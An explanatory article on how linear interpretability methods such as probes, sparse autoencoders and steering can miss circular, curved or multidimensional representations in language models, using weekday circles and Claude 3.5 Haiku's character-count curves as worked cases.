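# Nonlinear and multidimensional representations that linear interpretability methods can miss

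## What linear methods look for inside a network

A neural network computes its output in layers, passing a long list of numbers, called a vector, from one layer to the next. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They most commonly use linear methods, which look for each concept as a direction in the space of possible vectors. Much of what networks store has that form, but some doesn't. Researchers have found concepts arranged around circles and along curves, and some small networks that encode information in a vector's magnitude rather than its direction. This limitation matters most when a search finds nothing. If someone uses a linear method to look for an emotion-like state in a language model and doesn't find one, the state may be absent, or it may have a shape that the method can't detect.

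### The tools

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer holds a list of numbers called the activation vector. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), the list has 768 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a sentence. The word has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and tentatively favours counting as a feature any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The word doesn't imply any particular geometry, so a feature may turn out to be a direction, a circle or something else.

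A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a fitted weight and reads a property from the sum. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, for example, used linear probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2, Meta's family of models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews this study and many others.

A difference-in-means vector is computed without fitting, by averaging the activation vectors for examples that have a property and subtracting the average for examples that lack it. Arditi and colleagues computed such a vector for a chat model's refusals. As Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Arditi and colleagues added this vector to activations at its full length, but rescaled it to length one to delete its direction from the activations. The vector's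 length matters only in the first use, yet both uses count as evidence for a single "refusal direction".

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions, or atoms. Training minimises a loss with two parts. In the form that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, the loss for an activation vector x is

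‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where z = ReLU(Ex).

The matrix E turns x into one score per atom, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The columns of D are the atoms, so Dz is the reconstructed vector and the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each atom in use. Because a count has no useful gradient for training, a smoother penalty replaces it in practice. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers at Anthropic found an atom that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Dictionaries of this kind may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons describe it about as sparsely as autoencoder atoms do. Each neuron is also a direction, so using neurons changes which directions one examines but still relies on directions.

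All of these tools read activations without changing them. An intervention changes the activation vector during a run to test whether the output changes as predicted. When Anthropic's researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge atom, the model's answers shifted towards the subject of the bridge. Lee and colleagues insist on separating evidence from reading activations and evidence from interventions, because a probe can show that information is present without showing that later layers use it.

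Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and its reliability varies. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested it on 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that a single direction approximates some of the behaviours poorly. That may be right, but the differences would also point in varied directions if the training examples captured a behaviour inconsistently.

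### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea behind these tools goes back to word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if a fixed offset separated male words from their female counterparts. But such analogies often fail. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, solved 75% of them on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

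Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its modern form. They call a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space, so that an activation vector is a weighted sum

x = c₁W₁ + c₂W₂ + c₃W₃ + …

in which each W is the fixed direction of one feature and each c is the degree to which that feature is active. The step from the text to the c's can be as complicated as one likes. Only the step from the c's to the vector has to be linear. The list of features can also be longer than the list of dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. In a high-dimensional space there is room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, and they interfere little as long as few features are active at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) builds that last condition into the definition by capping the number of non-zero c's for any input.

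The direction along which a network writes a feature into the vector can differ from the direction needed to read it out. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text with 3 units of cat and 2 of happy gives the vector (5, 2). Reading along (1, 0) returns 5, a mixture of both features, while reading along (1, −1) returns 3, the right amount of cat. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) therefore treats linear representation and linear accessibility as separate assumptions. Probe weights and steering vectors cannot simply be swapped, even though both are lists of the same length.

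Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in 2024 that the usual wording of the linear representation hypothesis can be read in two ways. The weak form is that some features are linear directions, and the strong form is that all the features a network uses are. There is plenty of evidence for the weak form, since sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and many other properties have directions in one model or another. None of this evidence establishes the strong form, which a single good counterexample would refute.

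Lee and colleagues object that the weak form has the opposite defect. No result can refute it, because a defender can always reply that a feature that doesn't fit was not one of the "some". Yet most of the literature relies on this form. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. They propose that each claim should cover one feature, in a stated model, at a stated layer, on a stated set of inputs, and should say whether it concerns what a probe can read or what the model uses. This seems right. A probe that fails at one layer on one dataset then refutes a claim about that layer and dataset.

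### Olah's correction

In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic and was an author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote that the 2022 definition had combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, each with its own line. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, for which Olah gave two criteria. When two features are present, their vectors add (composition as addition), and when a feature is more strongly present, its vector gets longer without changing direction (intensity as scaling). Olah made the correction in response to work by Engels and colleagues, who had found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

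A circle shows how the claims come apart. Take two perpendicular directions u and v, each of length one, and number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Day k sits at

x = r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v), with θ = 2πk/7.

No single direction represents the day by itself. Reading along u gives r cos θ, which is the same for Tuesday and Sunday (0.62r), for Wednesday and Saturday (−0.22r) and for Thursday and Friday (−0.90r), so the seven days give only four distinct readings. A tilted axis can give seven different readings, but it still projects both halves of the circle onto one line, which puts days from different halves next to each other. The circle is also not two independent features, one along u and one along v, because the reading along u leaves at most two possible values for v. Engels and colleagues reserve the term multidimensional for such features, which no rotation or shift of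 the axes can split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

The radius r can represent how strongly the text brings up the day. Doubling r moves the point twice as far from the centre at the same angle, so it still represents Tuesday, but more strongly. If we add a vector for "this text is in French" that is perpendicular to the plane, we can still read the day and the language independently. Both of Olah's criteria therefore hold. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) states the general version, which it takes from Modell and colleagues. Each active feature contributes an intensity times a vector of length one, which may point anywhere within the feature's own subspace. If the subspace is a line, this reduces to the 2022 formula.

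Intensity as scaling still requires all points on a ray from the circle's centre to mean the same thing at different strengths. A network that put Tuesday at distance 1 and Wednesday at distance 2 in the same direction would break this rule. Olah thought the claim about addition and scaling was the one worth defending. If features turn out to have several dimensions, most existing methods need only modest changes, but without addition and scaling, researchers would have to reopen basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights.

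Two findings in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) complicate the interpretation of circles. First, ordered circles, like the one for the months, can arise when a network compresses a set of one-dimensional features into fewer dimensions. A circle on a plot therefore does not prove that the network has one two-dimensional feature rather than twelve one-dimensional ones. Olah had suggested checking for continuity. If "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single feature. Second, some features seem to encode a coordinate, such as the value of a cosine. Scaling one of those produces a different cosine, possibly an impossible one, rather than a stronger version of the same thing. So a circle can satisfy Olah's second claim, but whether it does depends on what the network uses the radius for.

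### Three departures from a single direction

A feature can depart from the one-line picture in three ways, and they cause very different amounts of trouble.

The mildest case is a feature that needs several dimensions inside a flat subspace. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, made up of all weighted sums of a few fixed directions. Yao and colleagues observe that linearity does not mathematically limit a feature to one dimension. A probe with two outputs can read a plane that represents the days of the week as easily as a probe with one output reads a line. The risk is that a method stops at one direction and recovers only a one-dimensional projection of the plane.

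Activation vectors may also form a curved set inside such a subspace, as they do in the weekday circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activation vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and dates. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Researchers call such a curve or surface a manifold, often without checking the strict mathematical definition. The flat subspace still contains every point, so a readout that keeps all of it loses nothing, but a straight path between two points can leave the curve. Halfway between Monday and Thursday on the weekday circle, the straight path passes at 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where no day lies. Steering along a single atom can push an activation vector off the curve in the same way, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest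 this is one reason such steering often works poorly. Plots can also mislead, because they usually show only the few directions along which the points vary most. Olah warned that the remaining variation, which looks like noise, may be what keeps neighbouring points far enough apart for the network to distinguish them.

The hardest case is a code that no fixed subspace separates. Elhage and colleagues give a simple example, which packs two numbers p and q, each between 0 and 1, into one:

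t = (⌊Zp⌋ + q) / Z.

The brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, p = 0.37 and q = 0.62, the result is t = 0.362. The first decimal gives p to within a tenth, and the digits after it give q. Both numbers share one dimension, so neither has its own direction. A network cannot compute rounding's sudden jumps, but it can approximate them with steep slopes. Even a rough version with Z = 3 kept more information than storing one of the numbers or their average. Elhage and colleagues doubted that large models do this widely. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found something related in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Some of these networks store successive items at different scales in shared directions, so any one direction carries information about several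 items.

### Two senses of "invisible"

A linear method can miss a representation in the sense that it cannot read the information. For example, if p and q are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear readout of q from the packed number t accounts for 1% of q's variation, although a readout that can pick out digits recovers q exactly. Linear methods can also fail on curved sets, depending on the property one tests for. Suppose texts that mention a weekday lie on the circle, all other texts lie at its centre, and no other direction marks the difference. The seven days average out to the centre, so the difference-in-means vector for "mentions a weekday" is zero. A linear probe also fails, because no straight cut separates a circle from its centre.

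The other meaning is that the method reads the information but does not reveal its structure. On the same circle, a linear probe can identify Tuesday perfectly. Along Tuesday's direction, Tuesday scores r and no other day scores above 0.62r, so a threshold of 0.8r picks it out. Seven such probes would identify all seven days without showing that the days form a ring. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, describes a toy code for coloured shapes in which a linear probe can predict "red" although the code has no feature for red. Sparse autoencoders can have the same problem. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that rebuilds activation vectors accurately must preserve their geometry somewhere in its scores. But that geometry may be spread over many atoms, and someone who inspects the atoms one by one will not find it.

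## Days of the week arranged in a circle

Engels and colleagues wanted to show that the weekday circle is a single two-dimensional feature rather than several one-dimensional features plotted together. To do this, they needed a test for whether a feature splits into simpler parts, a way to search for features that don't, and evidence that a model uses the features they found.

### When two dimensions make one feature

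Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which the feature is active. Suppose the list has two numbers. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes gives new coordinates a and b that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The feature is separable, meaning that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Knowing a then tells us nothing about b. The suggested example is the latitude and longitude of places.
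- The feature is a mixture, meaning that p(a, b) = w q(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) s(a, b), with w between 0 and 1. The symbol δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, so a share w of the inputs lies on a line and the rest lie off it. A code that gives each breed of dog its own direction is a mixture, because a text about one breed activates only that breed's direction.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible. Measured activations almost never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues soften them into two scores. The separability index is

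S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other, and the minimum runs over all rotations. A value near zero means that some choice of axes makes the coordinates nearly independent. In practice they try 1,000 angles and estimate I from a 40 × 40 grid. The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ).

The parameters v and c define a line, and M is the largest share of points that a thin band around any line can contain. Setting ε = 0.1 makes the band's half-width a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. In synthetic tests, the fullest band contained 64% of the points for a likely mixture and 18% for a feature that looked irreducible.

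A good candidate has a high S and a low M. But both scores only describe where the points lie, so a feature could pass both tests and still have no effect on what the model does.

### Finding the circle with a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder can help with this search, even though each of its atoms is a single direction. To rebuild a circle from two atoms, the autoencoder would have to use both for almost every point, and its training penalises each atom in use. Training therefore tends to spread many atoms around the circle, each covering the points near it, as happened in a toy autoencoder with ten atoms trained on one circle. Neighbouring atoms then point in similar directions, so one can search for the circle by looking for atoms with high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them).

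The method has three steps:

1. Group the atoms into clusters by cosine similarity.
2. Run the autoencoder on many activation vectors, set the score of every atom outside one cluster to zero, and add up what remains. Skip inputs that activate no atom in the cluster.
3. Project the rebuilt vectors onto the directions along which they vary most, called principal components, and either inspect the plots or compute S and M.

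Engels et al. sorted roughly 25,000 atoms at layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half of them by eye. Three clusters stood out: one for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. When they combined S and M differently, the ranks were 8th, 105th and 12th.

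These are high ranks, but eight clusters scored above the weekdays, and the months ranked much lower when the formula changed. The indices narrowed the search, and people recognised the result because they already knew the calendar. They would have been much more likely to overlook an ordering that nobody expected.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first tracked how strongly the feature was active. The circle's radius also varied with this intensity, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone. This fits Chris Olah's criterion that a stronger feature should have a longer vector in the same direction. A plot of only the top two components would have shown the cone from the side, without revealing the circle.

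In Mistral 7B, a larger model, Engels and colleagues divided the 65,536 atoms at layer 8 into about 2,700 clusters and inspected about 2,000. They found the days and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. They don't know why. There may be few such features, most may need more than two dimensions, or the clustering may be too weak, as it does fail on some other manifolds. The clustering also depends on a similarity threshold, which merges all the atoms into one cluster if it is too low and leaves each atom alone if it is too high.

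### What a linear readout gets right and wrong

Seven linear probes can each pick out one day on the circle without revealing the order of the days. Suppose we instead ask a single probe for the day number k, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, when day k sits at the angle θ = 2πk/7 on a circle of radius 1. The best possible fit is

estimate = 3 − cos θ − 2.08 sin θ.

| Day | Number | cos θ | sin θ | Best linear estimate |
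|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 4.00 |

The squared deviations of the day numbers from their mean total 28, and the estimates account for 18.6 of that, so R² is about 0.66. More data wouldn't help, because these points contain no noise. A linear function changes smoothly across the plane, but Monday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle with numbers six apart. The probe's estimates for both days therefore fall closer to the middle of the week, and Monday's estimate lies between the estimates for Wednesday and Thursday.

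Two coordinates solve the problem. One probe can read cos θ and another sin θ, both without error, and the angle they define gives the day exactly:

k = (7/2π) · atan2(sin θ, cos θ), modulo 7.

Linear probes can recover all the information if they are trained to predict the right pair of numbers. Otherwise, the order of the days shows only in the angles between the seven day detectors. The clustering of atoms uses these angles.

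The value of 0.66 applies only to the plane. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues show that word representations also contain faster oscillations, which complete two, three or more cycles for each cycle of the main circle. They prove that a linear probe can read a word's position more accurately as it uses more of these oscillations. In the seven-day example, adding cos 2θ and sin 2θ raises R² to 0.87, and adding cos 3θ and sin 3θ raises it to 1. A probe on the full activation vector might therefore predict the day number very well even if the model does not store the days along a line.

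### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them calendar arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 also has the circles, so a model can have them without being able to do this task.

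For the two larger models, the experimenters intervened at the token that names the starting day or month. They took the five directions along which activation vectors varied most and fitted a linear map from these to the point (cos θ, sin θ). To turn Monday into Thursday, they wrote Thursday's point into that plane and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the prompts. The averaging removes any copies of the day that the model holds in other directions. They set the new point using only the label "Thursday", not the activations of any real prompt about Thursday.

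They measured success in logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. In early layers, changing the circle shifted the logits towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. Changing the circle also usually worked better than swapping all five directions and leaving the rest alone. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. In another test, on layer 5 of Mistral, they placed points at many angles and at distances from zero to twice the normal radius. The answers suggested that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

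The experiments above used a plane fitted with day labels. Engels and colleagues also tried the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found without labels. They measured the average of the old answer's logit minus the new answer's, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral, the result was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the fitted one. When they applied both planes unchanged at layer 6, the fitted plane stopped working (0.03), but the autoencoder's plane still worked (−2.32). This comparison covers only one model and one task, but it is good evidence that the cluster of atoms corresponds to something the model uses, and that the fitted plane partly reflected details specific to layer 8.

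### Adding days without rotating the circle

If the days form a circle, a model could add three days by rotating three sevenths of a turn. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do compute with circular representations. Llama 3.1 8B apparently uses a different method. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

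For their main evidence, they trained a procedure to find a small subspace that carries the result of the calculation, then copied its contents from one prompt to another. When they copied from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where it added a stray hundred and wrote 114 for 14. It never named a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. So at this stage the model hasn't yet reduced the sum to a number from 1 to 12. Even on questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often computed the right sum and then failed to convert it to the right month.

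The model does the addition at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. At that token, Feucht and colleagues found no reliable circle of answer days or months until layers 22 to 25, although the circle at the token naming the starting day was present throughout. They found other circles at layer 18, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than weeks. In that layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the adding. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

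These results are consistent with the earlier interventions, because moving a point around the weekday circle changes the day the model starts from, before it does the addition. But they weaken a stronger claim by Engels and colleagues, that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circle seems closer to a format for storing a day before and after the calculation. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and looked for circles in just the top five principal components, so they could have missed a fainter circle at layer 18. The transplants don't depend on that search, though, and they independently point to ordinary addition.

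The shape of a representation can also depend on the question the model is asked. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) proposed several shapes for a set of values, fitted a linear projection to each shape and compared how well the projections matched on held-out examples. In three small models, a circle fitted calendar dates best when the prompt asked which person did something first, but separate clusters fitted better when it asked who was born in a particular season. Adding noise to the subspace that carried the dates harmed the models' reasoning, while the same noise in random subspaces had little effect. A search for circles in the season prompts could have found none even though the models were using the dates.

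### Circles from word counts

GPT-2's circles need an explanation, since that model can't do the arithmetic. Karkada and colleagues trace such shapes to the text itself. Word embeddings learn from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ),

which is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose that for any two months this depends only on the time between them. April then relates to May as October relates to November. If we write the values in a 12 × 12 table, each row is a copy of the row above, shifted one place. The main patterns in a table like this are sines and cosines, and the slowest wave, with one cycle per year, is the largest. Plotting the two strongest components therefore gives a circle. The faster waves are the higher oscillations that help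 linear probes.

The predicted shapes matched those in both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia counts. With the ambiguous "May" left out, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words also vary with the season, as "ski" does by appearing more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months.

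*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that principal component analysis also produces a circle when applied directly to a table of which months appear in which passages of Wikipedia, with no neural network involved. A circular plot alone may therefore reflect the calendar's effect on writing more than any calculation in the model. The same caution applies to the circular arrangements of emotions that researchers have found in language models. Both demonstrations concern months rather than weekdays, and the mathematical proofs cover word embeddings rather than full language models. Neither demonstration conflicts with the interventions, because a model can learn a circle from word statistics and then use it.

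### A ring or seven spokes

Engels and colleagues tested whether positions between the days on the circle also represent something, a check Olah had suggested for telling one continuous feature from several separate ones. They gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activation vectors from layer 30. The early versions lay towards Sunday and the late ones towards Tuesday. Through clustering, they had also found that "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

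Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave stronger evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, averaged the activation vectors at layer 28 for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model assigned to each day. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the activation averages.

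Next they moved the activation vector from one day to another in 50 small steps. Along the curve, the model's preferred answer passed through the days in order, from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. They also searched for activations that would make the output probabilities change smoothly, and the path they found was much closer to the curve than to a straight line.

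Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, dispute the continuous reading. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so a change there passes almost directly into the output. Gupta and colleagues instead moved the activation vector around the same kind of curve at layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and let the rest of the network respond. The response changed in steps, hardly changing near each day and changing quickly between days. The same steps appeared with arithmetic questions like those of Wurgaft and colleagues. So the smooth transitions are real, but they show how layer 28 maps to answers, not what earlier layers do with a point halfway between two days.

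To map the steps, Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. They found seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, which stretched inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier research had found that activations from ordinary text often sit in such regions, so Gupta and colleagues interpreted the spokes as a sign of seven separate states.

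This part of the evidence is only suggestive. For movement along the ring, sensitivity at points between the days was 3.7 times as high as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. Part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, although seven peaks remained when the experimenters excluded those names from the output. Gupta and colleagues say researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

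Their experiments on time of day seem more informative. They put 22 clock hours into sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and looked at the activation vectors for the day names. Later hours shifted a day towards the next one, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

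They also tested whether the small shifts affect the model's predictions. Given a prompt such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the model predicts an hour. Moving the day's representation up to halfway towards its neighbour along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large shift in another direction, taken from the difference between "late" and "early" phrases, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day, but seems not to do so along the arc between two weekdays.

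The model seems to represent confidence about which day it is by distance from the centre of the ring, rather than by position along the arcs, which again fits Olah's criterion. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", growing uncertainty moved the activation vector towards the centre, along the line of one of the two days. When the two days were equally likely, the distance from the centre had fallen by 21% to 27%, while the angle stayed close to one day or the other. For adjacent days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly.

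The last test used nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The points for each day were so scattered that they seemed to fill the gaps between days, but most of this scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted the whole ring. When Gupta and colleagues swapped all seven day names into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activation vectors, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven distinct clusters.

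Every excerpt in this test ended with the name of a day, so the test couldn't have detected a word like "weekend" in a gap. The earlier observation of "weekend" in a gap still stands, although the word could just as well be an eighth separate state as a point on a continuum. Separate states are also unusually easy to find for the days of the week, because there are only seven and people rarely need to refer to anything in between. Gupta and colleagues leave continuously varying concepts such as colour to future work.

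The dispute bears on whether the weekday feature is irreducible. Engels and colleagues correctly note that their softened definition doesn't require continuity. Under the strict definition, however, seven exact points would count as a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution and misses the rest. The mixture index would be about 0.29, compared with about 0.22 for a perfectly continuous circle, both well below the 0.64 of the synthetic mixture. It is therefore reasonable to call the weekday feature irreducible as a matter of degree, even if the spokes turn out to be the better description.

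The evidence for a two-dimensional arrangement doesn't depend on how that argument is resolved. A sparse autoencoder helped find a plane in which the days form a circle in calendar order, and moving an activation vector from one day's position to another's changes the model's answer. But nobody has yet shown that the early layers treat the positions between days as meaningful, and for the time of day, the best evidence indicates that they don't treat in-between positions as meaningful.

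## Character counts and beliefs represented along curves

A quantity with many values is better suited to a search for continuous curves than the seven weekdays are. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found several such curves while working out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, determines where to end a line of text.

### The line-breaking task

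Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a maximum line width. When the next word doesn't fit, the line ends with a newline token. To predict that token, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the document's line width and the length of the next word. The input gives none of these directly, because it is a sequence of token numbers rather than letters.

One test prompt has lines of up to 50 characters and ends with the 42-character line "element with atomic number 13, also called". Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring that line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new one. In a matching prompt about element 50, a space and "tin" add only four characters, so the word fits. For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku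 predicted the breaks with high probability.

### Counting characters

A linear probe on an early layer can predict the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about five characters. As with the weekdays, this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line, because a weighted sum of several waves can also track the count.

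Gurnee and colleagues also used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers with one dictionary. Ten of its atoms respond to the position in the line, each over a range of character counts. The ranges overlap, so at the word "called", one atom for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for about 45 to 65 were both active. The ranges get wider as the count grows.

The overlap suggested a continuous curve. To see it, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found the directions in which these averages vary most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance. The averages form a single twisting curve in these six dimensions, and it looks like a helix when plotted in the first three. Rebuilding the activation vectors from the ten atoms alone gave almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the atoms.

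Two interventions showed that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Deleting the subspace made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. The researchers also changed the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for another:

new vector = old vector − μ(true count) + μ(chosen count).

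They did this in three early layers, at the last two tokens of the prompt. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

The curve comes from attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Several heads in the first layer estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head covers a different range of counts, and its output lies almost on a straight line, but the outputs add up to a curve. Five heads in this layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

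This account also suggested a way to interfere with the model. Some of the heads respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in files comparing two versions of a program. Inserting this string into the aluminum prompt, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

### Why the curve bends

Gurnee and colleagues explain the shape as a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A straight line takes only one, but it would put neighbouring counts so close together that noise would make them hard to tell apart, unless the vectors for high counts were very long. Bending the line through a few extra dimensions moves neighbouring counts further apart without lengthening the vectors.

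A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose no vector may be longer than 1.

- On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 2/149 ≈ 0.013 apart.
- On a circle, they are 2 sin(π/150) ≈ 0.042 apart.
- In six dimensions, we can combine three circles of radius 1/√3 and go round them once, twice and three times as the count runs from 1 to 150. Neighbours are then about 0.090 apart, nearly seven times as far as on the line.

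Haiku's curve isn't exactly a closed loop, since that would put counts 1 and 150 side by side. But sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of its variance than the best set of directions of the same size.

The faster waves produce a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The vectors for nearby counts point in similar directions, those for counts somewhat further apart have negative cosine similarity, and at greater distances the similarity rises again. They found this pattern in the average vectors, in the atoms and in the weights of 150 linear probes, one for each count. As with the seven day detectors, someone has to compare the probes' directions to see the curve.

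The same ripples appeared in a simulation where each of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. This result makes it plausible that a rippled curve is an efficient solution, but it doesn't prove that training produces the curve because it is efficient.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The extra dimensions also make it possible to compare two numbers. Newline tokens represent the length of the preceding line along a similar curve. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more the head reads from that key's token.

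A circle is enough to show the principle. Put the count i at the angle ωi and the line width k at the angle ωk, both at radius 1. If a head rotates the count by an angle φ, the dot product is

cos(ω(k − i) − φ),

which is largest when k − i = φ/ω. The head therefore responds most when a particular number of characters remain, whatever the line width. If both numbers lay on a single line, the head could only multiply them, and the product i × k has no peak near the end of the line.

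Haiku has heads that work like this, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. In the ordinary activation vectors, the directions for counts and widths match only weakly, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Inside a boundary head, they found that the similarity reaches about 1 and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

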